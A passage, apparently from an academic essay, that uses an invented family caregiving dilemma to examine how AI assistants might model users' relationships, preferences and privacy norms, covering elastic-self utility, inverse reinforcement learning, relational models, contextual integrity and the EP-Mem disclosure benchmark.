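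1. If both cooperate, A's utility is (6 + 6γ) ÷ (1 + γ), which is 6.
2. If A cooperates and B defects, A's utility is 10γ ÷ (1 + γ).
3. If A defects and B cooperates, it is 10 ÷ (1 + γ).
4. If both defect, it is 1.
5. Srinivasa and Deshmukh assume that B is equally likely to do either. The expected utility of cooperating is then the average of lines 1 and 2, and that of defecting is the average of lines 3 and 4.
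6. The two averages are equal when 5(1 + γ) = 10(1 − γ), which gives γ = 1/3. Both are then 4.25, and for any higher γ cooperation is better.

With γ at 0, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5.5. With γ at 1, the figures are exactly reversed.

The threshold of 1/3 depends on the assumption in line 5. If A is certain that B will defect, cooperating is better once γ exceeds 1/9, because A gives some weight to the 10 points B would receive. If A is certain that B will cooperate, defecting remains better until γ reaches 2/3. A is therefore more inclined to exploit B when A trusts B to cooperate, an effect that trust between sisters does not usually have.

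Srinivasa and Deshmukh designed this as a model of the machine's own self, so that artificial agents would act responsibly without rules or penalties from outside. They did not go further and use the formula to describe a user so that an assistant could predict or serve her. *Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2022) tested the design on a simulated network of 100 agents that could forward or drop one another's messages. Forwarding reduced an agent's own payoff, and the agent benefited only through its identification with the sender. With γ at zero the agents dropped more messages than they forwarded, and forwarding rose rapidly as γ increased.

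This evidence concerns machines whose elasticity a designer can set, whereas nobody sets Ana's. The simulated agents also adjusted their distances, roughly by moving closer to neighbours who accounted for more of their utility than of their costs, and away from those for whom the reverse was true. This rule protects a network from freeloaders, but a daughter who followed it might grow more distant from her father as he became frailer.

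### Ana's decision in numbers

We can describe Ana with the elastic self by putting her at distance 0, her father at 1 and Ruth at 2. The payoffs below are invented. Looking after her father would be hard on Ana during her recovery. He would much rather live with her than with a carer, and Ruth would worry less.

| | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Father moves in | Live-in carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −4 | −1 |
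| Father | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Ruth | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | 0.25 |
| Utility (sum ÷ 1.75) | | 0 | 0.14 |

The carer is slightly better here. Moving in is better whenever 4γ + 3γ² is greater than 3, which happens when γ is above about 0.535. At γ = 0.6, for example, moving in is worth 0.53 and the carer 0.29. An assistant that put γ at 0.5 when the true figure was 0.54 would therefore recommend the wrong plan, and probably no one could measure a daughter's elasticity that precisely. Small errors in the payoffs can also change which plan is better. If Ana's loss from living with her father were 3.7 instead of 4, moving in would be better even at γ = 0.5.

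The model is therefore a poor way to decide for Ana, but it may still help an assistant notice which decisions are close. Suppose her surgeon says that lifting her father would be dangerous, and her payoff from his moving in falls to −10. The carer is then the better option at every value of γ up to 1, so the assistant would not need to know how much of herself she sees in her father. With the payoffs in the table, the choice depends on γ, so the assistant would do better to ask her.

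### Working back from choices

An assistant might try to learn the weights from Ana's past behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. People don't always choose what is best by their own standards, so researchers usually assume only that they are more likely to choose better options. In the most common version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best option.

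Suppose their father broke his wrist last year, the family had the same two options with the same payoffs, and Ana chose the carer. With β at 5, the probability of this choice would be 0.67 if her γ were 0.5 but only 0.23 if it were 0.6, so it would be evidence for 0.5 by about three to one. With β at 1, the probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.44, so the same choice would be little evidence for either value. So the assistant has to estimate how erratic Ana's choices are before it can learn anything from them.

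In an extreme version of this problem, described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone who reliably chose the worst option by her own standards would behave exactly like an ordinary person with the opposite tastes. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, so that decisions made after longer thought count for more. A "fine!" that Ana typed between two meetings would then be weaker evidence of what she wants than a letter she took a weekend to write. This is sensible, though people can also use the extra time to talk themselves into something.

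In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

This reason arises in Ana's case. Suppose the assistant thinks her γ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6. On average, moving in is worth 0.27 and the carer 0.21, so if it had to guess, it would say yes to Ruth. If it asked first, it could choose the carer for one value of γ and moving in for the other, for an average of 0.34. Asking is therefore worth about 0.07, and the assistant should ask unless the burden of interrupting Ana is greater than that. However, the calculation assumes that she knows the answer and that the assistant has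 considered the true possibility. If she is mainly thinking about her promise, asking how close she feels to her father won't reveal that.

Even with a complete record of Ana's choices, an assistant could not determine both her elasticity γ and her distances d from other people, because an elasticity of γ^k with distances d/k gives the same weights. For example, her father and Ruth get weights of 0.5 and 0.25 if γ = 0.5 and their distances are 1 and 2, but also if γ = 0.25 and their distances are 0.5 and 1. In the first case, Ana identifies with others more readily but feels further from her family. She would make the same choices between payoffs to these people in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter as long as nothing changes. But if exhaustion then halved her γ, her father's weight would fall to 0.25 in the first case and only to 0.35 in the second, and the assistant would not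 know which to expect.

It's also hard to infer motives. Suppose Ana visits her father every Sunday. She may go because she loves him, because she thinks a daughter should, or because Ruth would blame her if she didn't. An assistant could distinguish these motives only by what would change her behaviour. If she goes out of love, she could stay at home if her father were happier spending Sundays with his old friends. If she goes for fear of blame, she could stay at home if Ruth moved abroad and stopped asking. If she goes out of duty, she might keep visiting in both cases. But these situations may never arise, and most people act from several motives at once. Ana's motive matters for the reply to Ruth, because she might want help making the move possible if she acts from love, but help saying no if she is afraid of blame.

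### Enemies, double counting and fair shares

Because γ lies between 0 and 1 and distances are never negative, every weight in the elastic self lies between 0 and 1, so the model can represent indifference but not hostility. Suppose a man would happily lose a hundred pounds if his former business partner lost a thousand. An assistant that gave the partner a weight of zero would expect the man to accept a settlement that left both of them better off, but he would reject it. Allowing negative weights would fix the prediction, though the formula divides by the sum of the weights, which is zero if the man has a weight of 1 and the partner has a weight of −1. We could leave out the division, since it doesn't affect which option scores highest.

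The economist John Harsanyi excluded malice and envy from the preferences that count morally, but an assistant that refuses to act on a client's malice still has to know about it to predict what the client will do. A single number for how much one person cares about another, even if it can be negative, doesn't represent mixed feelings well. For example, Ana may want Ruth to be happy and also want her to lose an argument for once.

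The payoffs may also count the father's good twice, once for him and again for Ruth. Suppose that of Ruth's 4 points from the move, 1 is for her own relief and 3, half of his 6, are for her pleasure that their father is happy. With a carer, she gets only 1 point, half of his 2, for that pleasure. If we count only Ruth's own relief, the threshold for γ rises from 0.535 to about 0.65. If Ana's γ is 0.6, this changes the answer from moving in to having a carer.

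But it may be a mistake to remove all of it. If Ruth will lie awake whenever their father is unhappy, the lost sleep harms her, in addition to his unhappiness. If the 3 points only express what she wants for him, they are more like Parfit's wish for the stranger and should not count as a benefit to her. The assistant would have to work out which is the case, mostly from Ruth's messages. Groups make the problem worse. In a three-player game that Deshmukh and Srinivasa analyse, a player can identify with itself, with a group and with the whole world. The player's own payoff is then counted three times, once on its own, once in the group's total and once in the world's.

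Identification doesn't guarantee fairness either. Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, applied the model to a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. People most often offer around half, and they reject about half of offers of a fifth or less. By contrast, a proposer with an elastic self keeps everything if the other person's weight is even slightly below 1, because each pound is worth more to the proposer in their own pocket. The other player accepts, partly because the proposer's gain counts as their own.

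Chhabra and colleagues therefore added a fairness threshold, a share below which a player sees a payoff as a loss. With the threshold at half, proposers who identified closely with the other player offered more, and recipients turned down anything less than half. The original result also depends on treating every pound as equally valuable. If each extra pound is worth less than the last, a proposer who already had most of the money might give some away without any sense of fairness. But Ana's case probably needs fairness as well. Ruth gains 4 points from a plan in which Ana loses 4, and the weighted sum gives no reason to ask why their father can't live with Ruth.

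### Sympathy and commitment

Ana's promise to her mother does not appear in the table. Srinivasa and Deshmukh cite the economist Amartya Sen's attack on the idea that people only maximize their own preferences, but their model has trouble with a distinction Sen drew in *Rational Fools* (1977) between sympathy, in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare, and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, your concern is sympathy. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say Sen's whole argument depends on the difference between these two motives and narrow self-interest.

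The elastic self is a fairly good model of sympathy. When the father's payoff rises, so does Ana's utility, and Deshmukh and Srinivasa speak of an agent that "feels" gratified by another's success. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with γ at 1 who cooperates against a defector gets a payoff of 0 but a utility of 5. The model fits commitment less easily. Suppose Ana, her father and Ruth would each be exactly as well off with a carer as with a move. The formula then rates the two plans equally at every value of γ, but Ana would not, because she promised not to leave her father to strangers.

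*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes acting from commitment as choosing an outcome that one does not subjectively prefer. This sounds contradictory if a preference includes whatever a person would choose, but it makes sense if we take Sen to be separating what people choose from how well off it leaves them. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) argues that this isn't quite the right way to distinguish commitment from sympathy. He thinks they differ in the person's reason for acting, not in the welfare they expect. Ana might well feel better for keeping her promise and still be acting from commitment, as long as feeling better wasn't her reason.

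A defender of the elastic self could reply by letting Ana identify with a value. Deshmukh and Srinivasa already allowed abstract concepts into the identity set, but only if they could gain or lose from what agents do, and it is unclear what a promise could gain or lose. Sama, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment*, solve this with a table called a schema. It has a row for each value and a column for each measurable feature of the situation, and each row adds up to 1. In their simulation of people choosing between a taxi and a bus, the row for idealism gave carbon footprint a weight of 0.7 and cost, travel time and crowding 0.1 each. The agent scores each option on these features, uses the rows to work out how well the option serves each value, and combines the results using the weights γ^d as before.

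For Ana, a row called "keeping my word" could put most of its weight on whether strangers look after her father. Suppose this value is at distance 1, as he is, and gets 3 points if he moves in and −3 if a carer comes. At γ = 0.5, moving in is now worth 0.67 and the carer −0.56, so the promise reverses the earlier result. It would also remove the tie. But someone still has to decide when a carer stops being a stranger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a reward calculated moment by moment can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. For example, a camera in the father's kitchen could show a woman making soup, but not that Ana had made her mother a promise.

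Adding values also means the assistant must infer more from the same choices. In the simulation by Sama and colleagues, 66.5 per cent of 500 agents ended up choosing taxis, although the value they identified with most was idealism, which favours low emissions. This shows that choices can be a poor guide to values even in a system whose designers know exactly what the values are, but it isn't evidence about real commuters, because the researchers chose the schema.

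A more basic objection is that the reply would let enough extra comfort for Ruth outweigh a promise worth 3 points. Someone who reasoned like that would not really understand what a promise is. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a promise excludes some considerations from the decision instead of competing with them. Ana's promise might exclude her own convenience and Ruth's, but probably not a serious danger to her health, since her mother would hardly have held her to it then. An assistant could represent the promise as a rule with exceptions, and use the weighted sum only for options that the rule allows. It would need to learn the exceptions from Ana, who may never have thought about them.

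Some utility function fits any sufficiently consistent pattern of choices, whatever the motives, so economists can reply more generally that Ana's commitment needs no special treatment. That may be enough for predicting her choices, but the utility would no longer measure how well off she is. With the promise included, moving in scores 0.67, though Ana's own payoff is still −4. Her father's happiness may make up for some of that if she acts from sympathy, but perhaps for none of it if she acts only from commitment. An assistant that took the 0.67 as a measure of her welfare would have no reason to ask whether she needed help.

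## Relationships and who may be told what

With γ at 0.5, the elastic self gave Ana's father twice Ruth's weight, but Ruth is allowed to read about the surgery and he isn't. The assistant couldn't infer these permissions from any weight. It needs a model of Ana's social sphere, which consists of the people she deals with and the ties, roles, expectations and obligations between them.

A contact list has only names, while a graph of who knows whom would also show that Ruth and her father talk, so anything Ruth learns may reach him. Labelling the ties "sister" and "father" is of limited help. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a role label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to guide an AI agent, because it doesn't specify how to interpret a situation or settle a conflict. They would add norms, commitments and a model of what each side expects of the other.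 They mainly mean the agent's own role, but "sister" is just as abstract, since it fits both a woman who rings every evening and one who sends a card at Christmas.

A relationship also has a history, which the two people may remember differently. Suppose Ruth nursed her mother through her last year while her sister Ana was working abroad. Ana may remember a sad year when she flew home as often as she could, while Ruth may remember taking her turn at caring for a parent and think the next turn is Ana's.

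### Four ways of relating

*The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (Fiske, 1992) provides a vocabulary for such differences. The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed that people everywhere organize most of their dealings with each other using four relational models, which they combine and apply according to local rules. He noted that each model resembles one of the standard scales of measurement.

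| Model | What people attend to | Matching scale | In Ana's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Who belongs | Categories only | The sisters eat whatever is in their father's fridge |
| Authority ranking | Who is above whom | Order, without distances | Her employer decides which clients she visits |
| Equality matching | How far things are from even | Differences | Ruth nursed their mother, so it is Ana's turn |
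| Market pricing | Rates and proportions | Ratios | A live-in carer costs so much a week |

The scales matter because a question that makes sense in one model may be meaningless or insulting in another. If Ruth is matching turns, she can say that Ana owes her a year. If Ana thinks of the family as a single household where everyone helps when they can, she may be hurt that anyone was counting. If Ana still sees their father as ranking above his daughters, she may hear a remark that he would like to live with her as an instruction.

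In these terms, the promise to their mother may reflect her objection to care provided at a weekly rate. That would explain why a carer might stop being a stranger after three months, if by then she ate with him and stayed late without charging for it. The elastic self doesn't help here because it converts everyone's gains to one measure and weighs them in proportion, as people do in market pricing. It therefore applies market pricing to the whole family, with some members' gains counting for more than others'.

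An assistant can't tell from behaviour alone which model of a relationship someone is using. In *Meaning to Relate*, Fiske (2025) holds that a social relationship exists only when people act on some representation of it. He describes lying face down in the dust before a village chief in Burkina Faso to show respect. If he had been lying there to look at a beetle, it would not have been a social act. Similarly, Ana answers her employer's messages within a minute, even at night, but she may do so out of deference or because she has insomnia.

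Fiske thinks the models are innate. He cites an experiment in which nine-month-old infants watched one block bow to another and let it go first. They looked longer when the large block gave way than when the small one did, as though they expected size and rank to go together. That is some evidence for authority ranking, but he notes that nobody has yet designed a test of market pricing for infants who can't speak. Because the theory allows its four models to be combined freely and applied by local rules, it can also describe almost any family after the event. It may be most useful to Ana's assistant for suggesting questions, such as whether Ruth thinks it is Ana's turn.

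### What people expect of each relationship

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe relationships by what people think they are for. They distinguish four functions:

- care, which is help given because someone needs it, as when Ruth brought Ana soup after the operation;
- transaction, in which each side gives in return for a benefit, as when Ana works for her salary;
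- hierarchy, which coordinates people with unequal authority, as when her employer sets her deadlines;
- mating, which people rule out between relatives and usually at work, so that a compliment on Ana's figure would be welcome from a partner and objectionable from her manager.

People expect, tolerate or forbid different functions in different kinds of relationships, and the two partners may have different duties. For example, Ana's manager can tell her to redo a report, but she can't give him the same order.

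Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) measured such profiles in an earlier survey, *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They asked 423 Americans how far twenty relationships should serve each function, on a scale with zero as its midpoint. The relationship between boss and employee scored 85 for hierarchy, 29 for reciprocity, 8 for care and −92 for mating. The score for care averages very different answers (the standard deviation was 50), so the assistant could not use it to predict whether Ana's employer would respond to news of the surgery with flowers or with a question about the deadline. Relationships between parents and young children fell into a group with those involving bosses and teachers, while relationships between parents and adult children fell into a group with those between siblings. Ana's relationship with her father doesn't fit well in either group,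 because she used to obey him and he now needs her care.

In a second survey of 1,320 Americans, these expectations predicted how wrong people would find an action in a given relationship better than genetic relatedness, closeness or interdependence did. This counts against any model that reduces a relationship to how close two people are. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, later fixed several reporting errors and reversed the description of one result. People had judged an action more harshly when it weakened several functions of a relationship at once, not when it weakened one specifically.

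In 2021, the function called "reciprocity" meant coordination between equals, and romantic partners scored 85 on it. The 2025 version replaced it with "transaction", which means keeping track of benefits and expecting a return. Earp and colleagues now say that partners and close friends often avoid this. The change matters for Ana and Ruth, who may well be equals and still strongly object to keeping track of what they owe each other.

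Earp and colleagues stress that the model describes what people expect but does not show that they are right to expect it. If most people in Ana's town think a daughter should take her father in, the assistant can predict what the neighbours will think of her if she refuses, but it can't conclude from that that she should accept.

### Whose norm and whose secret

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), holds that sharing information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the context the information came from. In her later formulation, a norm covers the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it is shared. Ana's surgeon may tell the anaesthetist about her heart, but he may not tell her employer. Ana told Ruth about the operation in confidence, so if Ruth forwards a message about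 it to their father, the information is the same but the sender, recipient and terms have all changed.

But the norms of a context don't always favour the person whose secret it is. In many families a father would expect to hear that his daughter had been in hospital, so contextual integrity seems to support telling him. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, though she allows people to challenge them by appealing to the purposes of the context. Ana might argue that a family exists partly to protect its weaker members, and that her father would refuse the help he needs if he knew how ill she had been.

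The communication scholar Sandra Petronio would start from Ana's wishes. In *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002), she argued that people regard private information as their own and set rules for who may have it, a theory she called communication privacy management. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner, and the owners must then agree on who else may know, how much those people may hear, and what each owner may decide alone. People often leave these rules unspoken, and Petronio calls the resulting trouble boundary turbulence. Ruth, for example, may have promised to keep the surgery to herself but thought the promise covered the neighbours, not a man about to move in with the patient.

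On Petronio's account, their father isn't entitled to the news just because he is Ana's father. But he also owns some of the information in the case, because it concerns his health. Ruth told Ana, perhaps without asking him, that he can no longer live alone. The assistant now also holds Ana's secret, on terms that she and Ruth never discussed.

The two theories are most useful to an assistant together. Ana will never state a rule for everything in her mailbox, so the assistant needs to know what people in her position normally share with whom. When she or Ruth has stated a rule, the assistant needs to know whose rule overrides the norm.

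### How assistants store a social world

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that store what they learn about a user as a graph, with remembered items as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Some nodes hold original records, such as a message from Ruth. Others hold claims extracted from such records, such as that their father can no longer live alone, or broader generalizations, such as that Ana usually agrees to what Ruth asks. Some nodes cover particular fields, such as medical routines. Edges may put events in order, link a claim to its source or connect related memories.

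An ordinary graph edge joins two nodes, so it can't easily represent a promise that involves three people. Ana made a promise to her mother about her father, and separate edges from Ana to each parent would not show that the promise to one was about the other. Some systems use hyperedges, which join several nodes and can record the people, the occasion and the subject of the promise together.

As messages arrive, the system selects what to store, attaches it to the graph, resolves conflicts, merges or summarizes older material and removes some of it. Nguyen and colleagues warn against always resolving conflicts in favor of the newest claim. A new claim may replace an old one or correct a mistake, but both may be valid in different contexts. Suppose Ana tells Ruth on Monday that she can barely climb the stairs and tells her father on Tuesday that she is fine. A system that kept only the latest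 claim would record that she had recovered. A better system would record what she said to whom, because the difference between the two messages is good evidence that she doesn't want her father to know.

Deleting messages may not remove the information a system has derived from them. If Ana deletes every message about the operation, the system's memory may still contain a summary that describes her as tiring easily and avoiding lifting. To remove this too, the system must trace which claims it derived from the deleted messages. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably current systems do this.

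A system usually searches for memories that resemble a request and may then follow links to others. A search for "Dad moving in" would probably find messages about his house. The surgeon's advice about lifting doesn't mention him, so the assistant might find it only through its link to Ana's recovery. Following more links helps the assistant understand the question more fully, but it also exposes more secrets to the model that writes the reply. Nguyen and colleagues say that retrieval should avoid exposing unrelated personal history. However, the advice about lifting is highly relevant to their father's move, and the assistant still mustn't tell him about it.

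Existing tests would probably miss this kind of mistake. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of them check the final answer for correctness, but few check the graph. An assistant could correctly answer questions about Ana's family for years while its memory wrongly recorded that her father knew about the surgery.

### Levels, lists and exceptions

*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that sits beside an existing memory system and controls what a delegate may disclose. The user first writes a policy file that gives each contact a trust level. L0 is for the user and her assistant alone, L1 and L2 are each divided into a life domain and a work domain, L3 is an outer circle, and L4 is the public. Ana might put her family at L1-1 and her closest colleagues at L1-2, and by default neither group would be told information that belongs to the other.

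The policy file also assigns categories of information to levels. People at a category's level, or at more trusted levels in the same domain, may be told information in that category. A "penetrating" category is assigned to several levels, so Ana could let both family and colleagues know when she is on holiday. Events that fit no category go to L0.

Two lists handle the exceptions for each event. The whitelist adds people to the event's audience, and the blacklist removes them. Ana can fill in the lists herself, or a language model can infer them from her conversations. It whitelists people who took part in an event and know the truth about it, and blacklists those from whom someone has explicitly asked to keep it. The rule for combining all this is

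V* = B(W(V_base))

V_base is the set of pairs of a person and an event that the levels allow. Adding the whitelisted pairs, W, and then removing the blacklisted pairs, B, gives V*, the set that the assistant may disclose. Because removal comes last, a person on both lists for an event is not told about it.

Suppose Ana has put health at L1-1, and a neighbour at L2-1 drove her home from the hospital.

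| Person | Level | Allowed by default | Exception | May be told of the surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | L1-1 | Yes | None | Yes |
| Father | L1-1 | Yes | Blacklist | No |
| Neighbour | L2-1 | No | Whitelist | Yes |
| Employer | L2-2 | No | None | No |

For this event, V_base includes Ruth and the father, W adds the neighbour, and B removes the father. Ana could get the same result by putting health at L0 and whitelisting Ruth and the neighbour. But if she later added an aunt at L1-1, the aunt could hear about the operation under the first policy but not the second.

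The father's entry on the blacklist depends on somebody having said that he mustn't know. The language model has instructions not to infer this without evidence from the conversation. If Ruth obviously understood, and so Ana never said "don't tell Dad", the model should leave him off. As a close relative, he would then be entitled to hear about the surgery, unless Ana thought to add him to the blacklist herself.

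When a reply combines several events, the strictest level among them applies to the whole reply, and a reply that mixes life and work events is set to L0. The assistant could therefore tell people that Ana is missing a client meeting because of her operation only if they were on a whitelist. A blacklist on one account of an event doesn't apply to other accounts of it. Sun and colleagues chose this so that a person barred from the full story could still hear a vague part of it. But if Ana mentioned in a separate conversation that she can't lift anything until spring, and nobody asked to keep this from her father, the assistant could tell him when he asks for help with a wardrobe, and he might guess that she had an operation.

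Finally, EP-Mem rewrites the answer for each listener. It arranges the relevant events in a storyline, removes or blurs those the listener may not hear, and has a language model use the rest to write a reply in the user's voice. The full storyline might be that Ana had an operation, can't lift until spring and so can't look after her father yet. Ruth could read all of this. If Ana had blacklisted her father for both the operation and the lifting, he would read only that it would be better to wait until spring, and he would presumably ask why. If the listener may hear none of the storyline, the system politely changes the subject.

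The rule covers the question, the user and the person who receives the answer, but not what that person does with it next. In Nissenbaum's terms, it lacks a condition on passing the information further. This is a serious gap for Ana because Ruth may forward whatever she gets.

### How well it keeps a secret

Sun and colleagues built a test, EP-Bench, from ten invented stories. Each follows a person with a different occupation through roughly seven to eighteen months of private chats, group chats, social media posts and announcements. The main version has 427 conversations and 752 events, and three researchers agreed on the labels. The characters have secrets and cover stories. For example, a livestreamer tells her family she earns much less than she does.

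| Task | Without EP-Mem | With EP-Mem | With adapted guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an event at the right privacy level | Not reported | 94.0% | Not reported |
| Name exactly the people who may be told | 22% | 68% | 82% |
| Share of replies that leak a forbidden fact | 0.738 | 0.180 | 0.136 |

The last column shows results for EP-Mem after another AI system revised its guidance based on its mistakes. On fifty separate questions, the revisions raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 per cent, so much of the larger gain may not carry over to new cases.

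The rise from 22 to 68 per cent is also specific to one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sun and colleagues tried two other models on half of the stories, with 25 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named exactly the right people 64 per cent of the time without EP-Mem and 68 per cent with it, a difference of one question. Qwen3.6-27B scored 64 per cent both ways. Sun and colleagues respond that strong models often work out who already knows a secret, which isn't the same as working out who may be told. The distinction is fair, and adapted guidance still raised both models to 80 per cent or more. But an assistant built on a strong model would probably gain less from EP-Mem than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

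The low score without EP-Mem comes from withholding too much as well as from indiscretions. In one story, two colleagues warn a teacher that a pupil seems unwell. Both colleagues may be told about it by default, but the model without EP-Mem answered that nobody could be told. Keeping information back can also do harm, for example if Ana's assistant didn't tell Ruth about the surgery and Ruth arranged the move for next week.

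In the tests of permission and leakage, Sun and colleagues gave the system the relevant conversations, so it didn't have to find them. In separate retrieval tests on the easier version of the stories, the better of two memory systems found only about half of the relevant conversations in its first ten results. An assistant that didn't find the conversation about the surgery couldn't leak it, but it might tell Ruth that Ana was well enough to have their father. The main leakage figures also rely on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge which facts its own replies had used.

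A reply can also give a secret away even if it counts as free of leaks. In another story, a woman posts a video showing two cups of coffee on her table, and people ask who the second was for. With the adapted guidance, the system told her mother that it was for the photographer, a close friend that it was the woman's own, and a fan that the woman didn't remember but it might have been for staff. None of these replies counted as a leak, although the instructions forbid conflicting cover stories. The mother and the friend would need only one conversation to discover that something was wrong. Ruth and her father could discover conflicting stories just as easily, because they talk all the time.

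The stories describe Chinese social life, and the English version is an AI translation. Families elsewhere may differ on who should hear of an illness, and not everyone's life divides into home and work. A colleague who is also Ana's oldest friend has no obvious place in the scheme. More fundamentally, the test measures whether a system follows the user's policy, not whether the policy is reasonable. If Ana's father moves in, he has some claim to know that she couldn't catch him if he fell, but EP-Mem would count telling him as a leak.

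Mireshghallah and colleagues' CIMemories (2025) tests whether an assistant with a lasting memory of someone uses only the information that suits each task. Sun and colleagues tried EP-Mem on two of its user profiles. With prompts alone, violation rates were between 99 and 100 per cent. EP-Mem reduced the rate to 46.5 per cent, which is still high, and its replies contained 59.2 per cent of what they should have, more than any alternative. Simply filtering the memories reduced violations further, to 31.8 per cent, but the replies contained only 35.7 per cent of what they should have. Two profiles are too few to establish how large these differences are.

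Wang and Jiang's AgentSocialBench (2026) examines privacy risks in social networks of agents that act for people. If Ruth had an assistant too, whether Ana's secret was kept would depend on both assistants and on both sisters' policies. Sun and colleagues consider this benchmark and CIMemories limited to short exchanges or isolated tasks, while their own stories cover many months. All three leave open how an assistant would do with a real family, whose members can change their minds about a secret without telling anyone.

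### People who never agreed to be modelled

Ana's assistant knows Ruth only through Ana. Sun and colleagues let the user alone define each relationship, and acknowledge in a footnote that the other person might define it differently. They justify this with Petronio's theory, but its idea of co-ownership seems to support giving the other person a say. Suppose Ruth wrote to Ana that she was thinking of leaving her husband. Ana's memory system now holds this under Ana's policy, which Ruth had no part in setting, and if Ana has put family news at L1-1, her assistant may tell their father. An assistant could avoid this mistake by recording whose secret each fact was and keeping to that person's terms. It could start with the links from claims to their sources.

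The record may also be unfair to Ruth. If the sisters talk by phone and message each other only about errands, the graph will show Ruth as someone who is always asking for things. It will also include Ana's complaints to friends about Ruth, but not Ruth's complaints about Ana, so an assistant inclined to side with its user in a quarrel would find plenty to support Ana. Their father is probably worse off. The system may hold a good deal about his falls, money and moods, nearly all of it from his daughters, and he may not know the system exists.

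People have always kept letters and formed opinions of their relatives without permission, and Ana could hardly ask everyone in her mailbox for consent. Her own memory of Ruth is one-sided too. But unlike an AI system, Ana can't search fifteen years of messages in a second or work out from their timing that Ruth is short of money, and she doesn't share her memories with a company. Earp and colleagues call relationships between people and AI systems "layered" because the provider shapes the exchange. When Ruth writes to her sister, she is also dealing with a company she didn't choose. European data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption covers Ana keeping Ruth's letters, but not companies that provide the means of processing them.

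An assistant could store less about people like Ruth. It could keep what she said about herself separate from what Ana said about her, and discard guesses it doesn't need for writing replies. It would then be worse at predicting how Ruth would take a refusal, which Ana might very much want to know. It could also tell Ruth that a machine will read her messages, so that she can decide what to write and what to say by phone. But she would not have had that choice for the years of messages she sent before Ana had an assistant.

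## How one mind, or a machine, can model another

To predict how Ruth would take a refusal, Ana's assistant has to work out what Ruth believes and wants, and Ruth has put little of that in writing. People make such predictions about their relatives every day, and philosophers have three main accounts of how people do it. According to theory-theory, people apply general knowledge of how minds work. According to simulation theory, they use their own mind as a model of the other person's. According to the direct perception account, they can often simply see what someone feels or intends. Engineers have tried to build machines based on the first two accounts, and these machines have some of the weaknesses that critics found in those accounts.

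### Applying a theory

According to theory-theory, Ana predicts Ruth's behavior much as a mechanic predicts what a car will do. She knows, for example, that people who have already taken their turn at a hard job resent being asked again. She adds what she knows about Ruth and infers how Ruth will react. Most of this knowledge is tacit, so Ana couldn't write it all down, just as she couldn't write down all the grammar of her language.

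Theory-theory explains well why people make systematic mistakes about one another. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were handed. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had picked theirs wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that people who hear about this experiment don't expect such a gap. If they made predictions by running their own minds, which presumably have the same quirk, they should expect it. They seem instead to rely on an incomplete theory of buying and selling.

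The main difficulty with using a theory to predict people's conclusions is that it would have to cover every subject they think about. As the philosopher Jane Heal pointed out, what someone concludes about one subject can depend on anything else they believe. It is also often easier to predict other people's judgments by checking one's own. The psychologist Paul Harris gave the example of predicting which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical. Most people would just read the sentences and notice which ones sound wrong to them.

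### Running one's own mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a chess player who wants to predict his opponent's next move. He imagines having her position, beliefs and goals, uses his own decision-making to choose a move, and expects her to make the same one. He doesn't need general knowledge of how chess players think. Robert Gordon and Heal each proposed this account in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its main defenders. Simulationists reply to the lottery ticket objection that someone who reads a summary of the experiment may not properly imagine choosing a ticket, so their own decision-making doesn't reproduce the quirk.

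But a simulation can mislead if it starts from the wrong assumptions. Suppose Ana would rather get a blunt no today than a kind one next week. If she imagines how she would take the refusal herself, she will send Ruth two lines, and Ruth may be badly hurt. To simulate Ruth properly, Ana must already know that Ruth minds bluntness, and that knowledge looks like theory. Some researchers have settled on a mixture of theory and simulation. The psychologist Josef Perner, for example, first argued against simulation and later defended a hybrid version.

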